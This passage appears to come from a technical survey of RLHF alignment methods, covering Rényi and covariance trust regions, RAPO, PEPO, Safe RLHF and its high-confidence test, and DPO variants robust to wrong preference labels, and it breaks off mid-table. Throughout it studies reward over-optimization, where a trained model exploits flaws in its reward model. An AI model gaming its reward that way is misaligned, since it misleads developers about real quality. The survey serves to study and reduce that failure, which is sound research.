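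A Rényi limit also changes the form of the best policy, which now multiplies each reference probability by max(0, r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) and rescales the results to sum to one. The size of the limit determines the threshold t. At order 2, the multiplier is proportional to how far the reward exceeds t, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the reward. Responses with rewards below t get zero probability, which never happens under a KL penalty. In the ibuprofen example at order 2 with t = 0.5, the model would give A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. Removing C is desirable if the reward model scored it correctly, but the same rule would remove a good response that the reward model mistakenly scored below t.

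Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit caps the rise in average learned reward if the probability of extreme rewards falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive θ and K. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not the 1/t² example, whose tail is heavier. For that example, Hölder's inequality, a standard result, gives a finite cap at any Rényi order above 2. Zhang and colleagues' cap stays well above zero even when the limit allows the policy no change, so it rules out unlimited reward inflation but doesn't show that the inflation is small. Their cap applies to the learned reward and doesn't establish whether true quality improves.

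Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards that they deliberately made heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at a power of 10 it turns a score of 2 into 1,024. As the gold standard, they used scores on 128 held-out prompts from a stronger reward model that they had not used in training. On the transformed rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with Rényi orders from 2 to 10. They saw the same contrast when they trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model directly.

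They used the same penalty weight for every order. Because the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, higher orders also restrained the model more, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty of any kind. A comparison with heavier KL penalties would help settle this.

### The risk that training makes a model worse

A reward model's scores depend on the random seed and the set of comparisons used to train it. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) studies the risk this variation creates, defined as the probability that the trained model's average true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. The paper's October 2026 version derives the update that minimizes this risk and tests an approximation of that update on language models.

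They assume that the vector of learned rewards R follows a normal distribution whose mean is the true reward r* and whose covariance matrix is Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances σ² of each response's score, and the other entries are the covariances between errors in different scores. This assumption excludes heavy-tailed errors. It also excludes shared bias, because the errors must average to zero across possible reward models.

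Training then maximizes the average learned reward within a limit on how far the policy may move, known as a trust region. With d for the vector of changes in probability, π − π_ref, the limit is

½ · dᵀHd ≤ ε

The matrix H determines how heavily each change counts. For small changes, a KL limit corresponds to an H with 1/π_ref(y) on the diagonal, so adding a percentage point to the probability of a rare response uses up more of the limit than adding one to that of a common response. This H does not depend on how reliable the rewards are.

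Banerjee and colleagues prove that H = Σ gives the lowest risk, provided that the update is too small to reduce any response's probability to zero. The proof turns on one vector v, the direction in which H would move the policy if the rewards were correct. The actual update improves true reward exactly when Rᵀv is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution, so the risk is

Φ( −vᵀr* / √(vᵀΣv) )

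where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The fraction is a ratio of signal to noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is largest when v is the direction that H = Σ produces. If errors in different scores are independent, this gives a simple rule for each prompt:

change in probability of y ∝ (R(y) − c) / σ²(y)

Here c is the average reward for the prompt, in which each response counts in proportion to 1/σ².

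Suppose that in the ibuprofen example the scores for A and B have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the score for C has a standard deviation of 3 because annotators rarely saw such replies. The formula gives a risk of 17% for a small update under a KL limit and 7% under the covariance limit. Now suppose the reward model scores C one standard deviation too high, at 3 instead of 0. The KL update moves probability from B equally to A and C, which leaves the average true reward unchanged. The covariance update moves 92% of the probability it takes from B to A and 8% to C.

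Banerjee and colleagues use a similar example with three options and a reference policy that picks each equally often. The worst option has the least certain score. When they ignored the uncertainty, 39% of simulated reward estimates led to a policy worse than the reference, compared with 0.15% when they took it into account. The second figure cannot be a direct count, because 0.15% of the 1,000 simulated draws they report would be 1.5 draws.

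Dividing by the variance limits both increases and decreases in the probability of responses with uncertain scores. If the reward model correctly scored C at 0, half of the probability A gains would come from C under the KL update, but only 8% would under the covariance update, with the rest coming from B. The method therefore largely keeps the reference policy's behavior wherever the reward model's scores are uncertain. This is sensible if the reference policy behaves well in those cases, but it does little to remove a harmful response that the reward model cannot score reliably. Using an ensemble's lowest score would make such a response less likely.

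### How much reward models disagree

The method can help only if some scores are more reliable than others. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 50,000 comparisons and scored the same responses with all ten, on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance of the scores for preferred responses ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, so a standard deviation of about 2 was typical.

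Part of this disagreement is harmless, because comparisons do not fix a reward model's zero point. The difference between the scores for the preferred and rejected responses does not depend on the zero point, but it also varied across reward models, far more for some comparisons than for others. Its variance averaged 2.37 on chat, 1.56 on safety, 0.80 on a harder set of chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning.

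The ten models were final layers on top of the same frozen language model, with 20,480 trained parameters in total. Because all ten relied on that language model, their disagreement cannot reveal errors that come from it. Reward models trained separately from the start might differ more.

In simulations with known true rewards, 50 to 1,000 options and widely varying uncertainty, the covariance limit had a risk of 5% to 7%, compared with 16% to 19% for a limit that ignored uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward, as Coste and colleagues had done, did not help when the multiple was small and raised the risk when it was large. The covariance limit had no advantage when all scores were equally uncertain. It also needed a decent estimate of the variance. In one test with only three ensemble members, its risk was 5.2%, compared with 3.4% when uncertainty was ignored.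 With five members, its risk fell to 2.3%.

### Risk-aware policy optimization

The exact method can't be applied to language models. A response of a few hundred tokens has such a tiny probability that the covariance limit can't be computed, and no usable update is small enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. Banerjee and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, risk-aware policy optimization (RAPO). It replaces each reward with (R − c)/σ², estimates σ² from the disagreement within an ensemble, and keeps PPO's usual KL penalty. Because PPO draws only one response per prompt in their setup, c is an average over a batch of different prompts.

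An experiment compared this shortcut with the exact method on 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, few enough to solve every version exactly. The exact method left the policy no better than the reference in 23.5% of cases. RAPO matched that figure when the reference policy chose all candidates equally often. When the most likely candidate was 20 times as probable as the least likely, the figure rose to 27.3% for RAPO, compared with 31.8% for ordinary rewards with a KL limit.

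The full experiments used 20 reward heads trained on a shared model. One head at a time provided the reward, and the other 19 were used to estimate the variance. The gold standard was a separate reward model fitted to human preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the trained model scored no better than the reference policy.

| Model and method | KL up to 0.5 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
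|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, PPO | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

Ordinary PPO became riskier as the model moved further from the reference policy, consistent with the 2022 over-optimization curves. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty (λ = 0.1) performed about as well as ordinary PPO. RAPO performed better in nine of the ten comparisons, and by a wide margin on the larger model.

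There are reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The reward models were poor, with reward heads that agreed with human preferences on only 58.6% of held-out pairs. In the paper's description of the Qwen results, most of the percentages are based on 20 runs, but its table of sample counts lists between 60 and 69. Ordinary PPO does not use the ensemble's variance, yet its failure rate at the tightest limit rose from 28% to 48% when the ensemble shrank from 20 members to 5. Something other than the quality of the variance estimate must have differed between those runs. RAPO still had the lowest failure rate at every ensemble size.

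Risk here also means only the chance that a whole training run fails, judged by average reward. So a model that improves on average but gives disastrous advice once in a thousand replies counts as a success. Methods that train on the worst outputs address that problem separately, and appeared from 2024. The definition also leaves out how much worse a failed model is.

### Caution without a reward model

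DPO trains directly on comparisons, so there are no reward scores to combine or discount, but it still over-optimizes. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tracked the win rate of DPO models against their starting models on an automatic benchmark. The win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not select the best version.

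Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate DPO model on each. A small shift in the loss slightly reduces the reward gap that each model learns from a given win rate. To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of the models gives to each response, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to one, so a response remains likely only if none of the models gives it a low probability.

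In the ibuprofen example, suppose one model learned from misleading comparisons and gives A, B and C probabilities of 38%, 28% and 34%, while the other learned correctly and gives 56%, 41% and 2.5%. The lower probabilities for each response are 38%, 28% and 2.5%. Dividing each by their sum, about 68%, gives 55%, 41% and 4%, leaving aside the correction. Developers cannot list all possible responses to a real prompt, but they can draw one from either model and accept it with probability equal to the lower of the two models' probabilities for that response, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. Here they would need about one and a half attempts on average. Prompts on which the models disagree more take more attempts, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a system might decline to answer after too many failures.

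The guarantee compares PEPO's model with any other policy π* that one might have wanted. With high probability, the shortfall in reward minus KL penalty shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C* measures how well the data covers π*:

C* = average over prompts of the sum over y of π*(y|x)² / π_data(y|x)

Here π_data is the distribution that the responses in the dataset came from. If π* always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data for its prompt, C* is 10. Guarantees for standard DPO use the largest value of this quantity over all policies, so a single response that is almost absent from the data can ruin the guarantee, even if no sensible model would give it. Earlier cautious variants of DPO also avoided this problem, but they required knowing π_data, which developers don't know when the responses come from other companies' models.

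The theorem applies only to finite lists of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. With 100 prompts, 1,000 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires an ensemble of 75 models, but two or three were enough to prevent the decline in the experiments. Larger ensembles made the results worse for two of the language models because the data was split into smaller parts. The main experiments also combined the models token by token to save time, but the proof covers whole responses.

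PEPO still did well in those tests. On data with responses from a mixture of outside models, it beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for chi-squared preference optimization, a DPO variant that corresponds to Rényi order 2. Because PEPO produces a rule for combining several models rather than a single set of weights, Barla and colleagues consider it suitable only for the last step of training. Developers who follow preference training with further reinforcement learning could not use it as it stands.

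## From 2023: limiting average harm, and proving the limit holds

Over-optimization comes from inaccurate rewards, but accurate rewards can also lead to harm, because people may find a dangerous answer useful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer does more of what the user asked, but a refusal is safer. The method, developed at Peking University, scores helpfulness and harm separately, then trains the model to maximize helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit.

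### Separate scores for help and harm

Annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The cost model C has a longer loss. With y₁ for the more harmful response of a pair and y₂ for the other, it is

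−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))

where s is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which supplies the zero point that comparisons alone cannot. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training put between 85% and 96% of responses on the correct side of zero.

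### A price on harm

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize average R(x, y), subject to average C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit by setting how heavily cost counts against reward. The model trains to maximize R − λC, with the usual KL penalty. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

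In the ibuprofen example, suppose β = 1, the faulty reward model scores the dangerous response C at 3, and the cost model correctly assigns costs of −1 to A, −2 to B and 6 to C.

| Limit on average cost | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 44.3% | 36.2% | 19.5% |
| −1 | 0.27 | 47.6% | 45.8% | 6.5% |

With a limit of 0, the penalty weight stops rising while the model still gives the dangerous response almost one time in five, because the negative harm scores of A and B offset that response's positive score in the average.

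Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model from early 2023, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. Annotators judged 53% of Alpaca's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Humans also rated the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca.

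These gains reflect the new prompts and labels as well as the multiplier. A better test of the multiplier compares it with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, none of which gave as good a balance, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same best policy. The multiplier's practical advantage is that developers can state a limit and let training find the weight.

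Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness in the table "safety compensation". When they retested the published Safe RLHF model, its replies had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, but the cost model that scored them still rated 9% unsafe. GPT-4 rated 49% of replies unsafe, on a partly different set of prompts.

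Their remedy penalizes max(C, 0) instead of C, so safe replies cannot offset unsafe ones. The penalty weight never falls, and it rises, up to a cap, as long as any sampled reply has a positive cost. In the ibuprofen example, a weight of 1 on positive costs would cut reply C's share to 0.13%. In their tests, the share of unsafe replies fell to 4% as judged by the cost model and 28% as judged by GPT-4. That is a real improvement, but the cost model is not an independent judge because it also guided the training.

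### A test before release

Safe RLHF adjusts λ using replies sampled in training, but it gives no probability that the finished model will meet the limit on new prompts. In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues added a probabilistic guarantee with high-confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). It uses the Seldonian design, in which an algorithm returns a model only if the model passes a test on held-out data. HC-RLHF has four steps.

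1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set. One experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test.

2. Train a candidate to maximize reward, with a KL penalty, under an inflated bound on cost: mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where τ is the limit.

3. Let the candidate answer the prompts in the safety set, score the m replies with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on how far the mean cost lies above τ:

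   U = (sample mean of C) − τ + t · s/√m

Here s is the sample standard deviation, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

4. Return the candidate if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The inflation in step 2 is there because training repeatedly selects for low measured cost on the same prompts, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues set

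K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n

where B is the batch size, n is the size of the safety set, and t and t′ are the matching quantiles. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 128 replies and a safety set of 4,000, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 4, training must then push the mean about 2 below the limit. Like any penalty on the standard deviation, this bound can count an unusually safe reply against the model.

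Suppose a candidate's measured costs average 0.3 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 8. The candidate passes with 4,000 replies, where the margin is 0.16, but fails with 100, where the margin is 1.03. The published pseudocode doesn't subtract τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but a literal implementation with τ = −9 would accept a model with an average cost of −5.

### The theorem and its assumptions

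By the theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model whose true mean cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This holds because the algorithm can return such a model only if U ≤ 0 while the true mean is above the limit. In that case the upper confidence bound is below the quantity it is supposed to bound, which happens with probability at most δ.

A developer could run the same test after Safe RLHF, DPO or any other training method and get the same guarantee, as long as training never uses the safety set. The inflated bound only makes the candidate more likely to pass.

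The guarantee also covers only a single attempt. If ten candidates are just above the limit, and each has a 10% chance of passing a test on fresh data, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. A developer who retrains until something passes therefore needs a smaller δ for each attempt. Because "No Solution Found" counts as safe, an algorithm that never returned a model would also satisfy the theorem. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that developers might fall back on a base model when the algorithm returns none, but the theorem does not cover that model.

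The theorem bounds only the mean cost, so a model can stay within the limit even if a few of its replies are very harmful, especially since negative costs offset high ones. If 95% of a model's replies have a cost of −12 and 5% have a cost of 20, the mean is −10.4, and with 4,000 test replies the model would comfortably pass a limit of −9. Later methods constrain the whole cost distribution, for example through stochastic dominance.

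The t-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. This assumption is reasonable for thousands of replies with moderate costs, but not for small tests of models with rare failures. Suppose 99% of replies cost −0.1 and 1% cost 20, so the true mean is 0.10 and the model breaks a limit of 0. A test of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the model passes, although δ is meant to limit the chance of a wrong pass to 10%. With 4,000 replies, the model would almost always fail. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need the normality assumption, but for costs between −30 and 30 its margin with 4,000 replies is 1.02, about six times the t-test's margin when the standard deviation is 8.

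Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the safety set. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when users rephrase requests to evade detection or when harmful prompts become more common.

The assumption about the cost model is the hardest to defend. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the two loss terms that tie Safe RLHF's costs to the safe and harmful labels, and trained on comparisons alone. Subtracting 5 from every cost would leave that loss unchanged, but could make a failing model pass the test. A limit of 0 or −9 therefore has no fixed meaning in their experiments, although they describe replies with positive costs as harmful.

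Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero in Safe RLHF's cost model, because k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. The loss that Dai and colleagues published avoids this imbalance by repeating each response's label in every comparison that includes it. If the labels are consistent and the model can fit each score freely, every safe response ends up below zero.

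More worryingly, in one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". They instead trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels, and it matched human judgments in about 92% of cases. A 90% confidence level for the mean score does not account for the roughly 8% of cases where the classifier and humans disagreed.

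### Thirty runs without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues checked the theorem by running HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. Each run used 1,000 training prompts resampled from a common pool. None of the 30 models had an average cost above the limit on a large held-out set.

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure:

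p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30 the bound is 9.5%, so the experiment only just supports the claim that the method fails at most 10% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 runs, and 1% would take 299. For large n the bound is close to 3/n. The same formula applies to single replies. If none of 4,000 replies is harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about one in 1,300.

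The 30 runs are weaker evidence than the formula suggests because they share a pool of prompts and are not independent samples of new data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model. A stronger experiment would deliberately train candidates that slightly exceed the limit and count how many pass.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared the two methods at five limits, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. We would expect this from a method that aims below the limit, but they ran each setting only once. They also asked a GPT-4 model to compare replies to 100 test prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF on 29, with the rest tied, a gap that chance could just about explain. The result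 was clearer for helpfulness, at 55 to 30.

### Later guarantees, 2025–2026

A multiplier responds to costs after they change, so the average cost can swing above and below the limit during training. Pandit and colleagues say that guarantees for such methods hold only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of many versions of a large model is impractical.

Several theoretical papers study whether the optimizer reaches a good solution. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) first trains a model with ordinary DPO to supply reward information, then fine-tunes under a multiplier. It bounds how much reward is lost and how far the result exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the last model that training produces. *Policy Gradient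 Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does not use a fitted reward model and covers conversations of varying length. HC-RLHF's test, by contrast, applies to whatever model the optimizer produces.

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty. With J_C for the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, training maximizes

average reward − λ · max(J_C, 0)

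The penalty applies only when the average harm is over the limit, so safe replies can still offset harmful ones, unlike in Peng and colleagues' version. According to their theorem, the exact optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Two such rewards can differ by 2R_max, so the minimum λ should be 2R_max/ε. For R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be at least 200. In practice they use a moderate λ without knowing R_max, and the theorem does not cover the models they trained.

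*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) instead limits how often a model gets worse on safety examples. The method protects an aligned model during later supervised fine-tuning, which can erode its refusals. For each example in a safety dataset, it measures how much fine-tuning raises the loss on the desired safe reply. That loss may rise by more than T on at most a share α of the examples.

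Counting violations gives no usable gradient, so the method trains on a stricter, smoother condition. With T = 0.1 and α = 5%, the average of max(rise, 0) must be at most 0.005, which guarantees that no more than 5% of examples rise above 0.1. Each training step follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, with the smallest correction needed, if any, to keep violations from increasing too quickly. The guarantee requires exact gradients, so sampling in small batches can break it. It also covers only the examples in the safety dataset, and the probability of a prescribed safe reply is not the same as the harm in what the model actually writes.

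*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the limit to training itself, because people may inspect or even deploy intermediate models. It proves that, with high probability, every model run during training meets the limits on average harm, including the slightly altered copies the method uses to find a direction of improvement. Developers must start from a model they already know is safe by some margin.

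The method adds η · log(margin) to the objective for each limit, where the margin is the distance to the limit and η sets the term's strength. As the margin shrinks, the logarithm falls without bound, which pushes the model away from the limit. The method computes a cautious estimate of the margin from evaluators' yes-or-no judgments of safety. Evaluators also compare replies from the current model and an altered copy, generated with the same random seed so that the replies differ only because the models do. The method keeps each step small enough that it cannot cross the limit.

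The theoretical bound on human labor is impractically large for language models. For a model with p parameters and an accuracy of ε, the bound on the number of human judgments grows with ε⁻⁸ + p⁵ε⁻⁷. With only 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, the second term is 10²². Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term does not depend on p, but with 1,000 parameters it dominates only when ε is below 10⁻¹⁵. These are upper bounds, and the experiments, on an artificial problem and a language-model task, needed far fewer judgments. In the experiments, the method stayed within its limits throughout, while a method with a multiplier crossed them repeatedly but came closer to the best achievable reward.

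## From 2024: training on wrong preference labels

The reward and cost models in the previous two sections learn from annotators' comparisons, and some of those comparisons are wrong. An annotator may misread a long answer or habitually choose the longer response. DPO tends to give mislabeled pairs a large weight, so from 2024 researchers changed the DPO loss to reduce their effect on training.

### How many labels are wrong

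Papers on this problem often cite a figure of 20% to 40% wrong labels for common preference datasets. That is close to how often annotators disagree, which is not the same as how often they are wrong. If two annotators each make independent mistakes at rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². By this formula, the 73% agreement in the InstructGPT data implies a mistake rate of about 16%, and the 61.7% agreement on overall preference in the Safe RLHF study implies about 26%. These estimates are too high if annotators disagree because they want different things, and too low if they tend to make the same mistakes, which count as agreement.

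Collecting more data may not solve the problem of wrong preference labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can control which prompts and responses they collect, but that the preferences stay noisy because people are inconsistent and subjective. Labels from AI judges also contain errors.

Since nobody knows the true labels, researchers usually flip a known share of a dataset's labels, train on the result and test on unflipped data. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses two models of noise. In one, every label flips with the same probability ε. In the other, annotators pick the better response with probability σ(α · gap), where the gap is the difference in true reward and a smaller α means less reliable choices. With α = 0.5, they pick correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 52% of the time when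 it is 0.2.

Errors of this second type do fairly little harm. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes choices of this form with α = 1, so a smaller α only makes DPO learn every reward at α times its true size. The ranking of responses stays the same, and the developer could restore the original policy by lowering β in proportion.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction for random flips in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Let m be the model's implicit reward for the truly better response minus that for the other, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss. If labels flip with probability ε, then on average

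loss on the recorded order = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

loss on the reversed order = (1 − ε) · L(−m) + ε · L(m)

Multiplying the first line by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−m) and leaves (1 − 2ε) · L(m). So the developer can recover the average loss on clean labels by training on

[(1 − ε) · L(recorded order) − ε · L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, this is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss with the label reversed. Both weights grow quickly as ε approaches 0.5.

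| Flip rate ε | Weight on recorded order | Weight on reversed order | Comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

The last column gives 1/(1 − 2ε)², which applies to pairs on which people are about evenly split. At ε = 0.5 the labels are random, and the formula divides by zero. The formula applies again above 0.5, because labels that are wrong 60% of the time carry as much information as labels that are right 60% of the time.

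The correction is unbiased, but it can fail on a finite dataset. Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the corrected loss on a single pair equals L(m) − m · ε/(1 − 2ε), where m is now the margin in favor of the recorded order. This loss falls without limit as m grows. If each pair has only one label, as is common, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin on every pair, including the wrongly labeled ones.

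The developer also has to know ε. Suppose people prefer one response 95% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, so 86% of the labels favor that response. With ε = 0.1, the correction recovers (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 95%. A developer who guessed 0.3 would get 140%, which no model can match, so training would push the model toward certainty.

### Methods that don't need the flip rate

Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and other researchers proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Its loss for a batch of pairs is

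−β′ · log(average of exp(−L/β′))

where β′ is a setting separate from DPO's β. The gradient multiplies each pair's usual weight by exp(−L/β′), then rescales. With β′ = 1, this factor is σ(m), the probability that the model itself gives to the recorded label. In ordinary DPO, a pair with m = −3, where the model strongly disagrees with the label, has a weight of 0.95, and a pair with m = 0 has a weight of 0.5. Dr. DPO changes these weights to 0.045 and 0.25 before rescaling, so it mostly learns from pairs on which the model is undecided.

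Dr. DPO reweights the training data to make the loss as low as possible, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the original data distribution. Researchers describe it as a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), but DRO normally gives more weight to high-loss examples, which tend to include the wrong labels.

Kim and colleagues do train for the worst case, but only over the preference for each pair, leaving the prompts and responses as they are. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer one response. This can come from several votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model. The true probability p may be anything that satisfies

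(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

The worst p is the one furthest from the model's current prediction, so it is q plus or minus √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues show that, apart from the cutoff, using this value adds a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m| to the DPO loss. The penalty discourages confidence, most of all when q is near one half. With ρ = 0.1, the model learns a preference of about 56% from an estimate of 70%, and no preference at all from an estimate of 60%. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. Developers with such data have to soften the labels by hand first.

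Many datasets contain rankings of several responses. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. They allow each recorded ranking to be wrong with probability up to ρ and assume the worst about what the true one might be:

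robust loss = (1 − ρ) · loss on the recorded ranking + ρ · loss on the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's own ranking, so sorting the scores is enough to find it. This avoids checking every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four responses and more than 3.6 million for ten. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the model's implicit rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the recorded ranking is A, B, C. The loss is 0.72 on that ranking and 3.72 on the worst one, C, B, A. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87.

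These methods shift the learned probability in different directions. The next table shows the probability each would teach the model when people truly prefer a response 95% of the time, assuming plenty of labels for similar pairs and a model that can fit them freely. If 10% of the labels are flipped, that response is marked as preferred in 86% of them. If 60% are flipped, the figure is 41%.

| Method | 10% of labels flipped | 60% of labels flipped |
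|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86% | 41% |
| Debiased DPO, assuming ε = 0.1 | 95% | 39% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 97% | 33% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 75% | 50% |
| Listwise method with two responses, ρ = 0.05 | 82% | 44% |

Random label flips at a rate below one half weaken a preference without reversing it. Debiased DPO and Dr. DPO strengthen it again, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong. DPO-PRO and the listwise method weaken it further, which does some harm when most labels are right but limits the damage when most are wrong. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 would also turn a real 55–45 split of opinion into near certainty.

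### Tests with random flips

Three papers from 2026 compare Dr. DPO with DPO, and two of them also include debiased DPO. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured how often Pythia-2.8B preferred the right response on unflipped test pairs. Zhu and colleagues used a separate reward model to score replies from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on safety preferences and used a GPT-4 model to judge its replies.

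| Test | Labels flipped at random | DPO | Debiased DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, accuracy | None | 63.3% | – | 66.2% |
| | 40% | 57.0% | – | 58.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, reward score | 30% | 2.66 | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Liu and colleagues, win rate | None | 44.2% | 46.5% | 57.4% |
| | 30% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 52.9% |

Both corrections beat DPO in every row where they appear. The two are practically tied in Zhu and colleagues' test, where scores varied by 0.13 to 0.18 between training runs, but Dr. DPO is far ahead in the safety test. Most of that lead existed before anyone flipped a label, so resistance to the added flips can't explain most of it. The original labels may contain many errors, or Dr. DPO may push preferences further than DPO does. Each of the three papers promotes a competing method, which came first or nearly first in that paper's tests.

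The results for DPO-PRO are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared its replies with the dataset's preferred ones. The table shows the win rates. DPO-PRO has a range because they tried three values of ρ between 0.008 and 0.1.

| Judge and share of preferences flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
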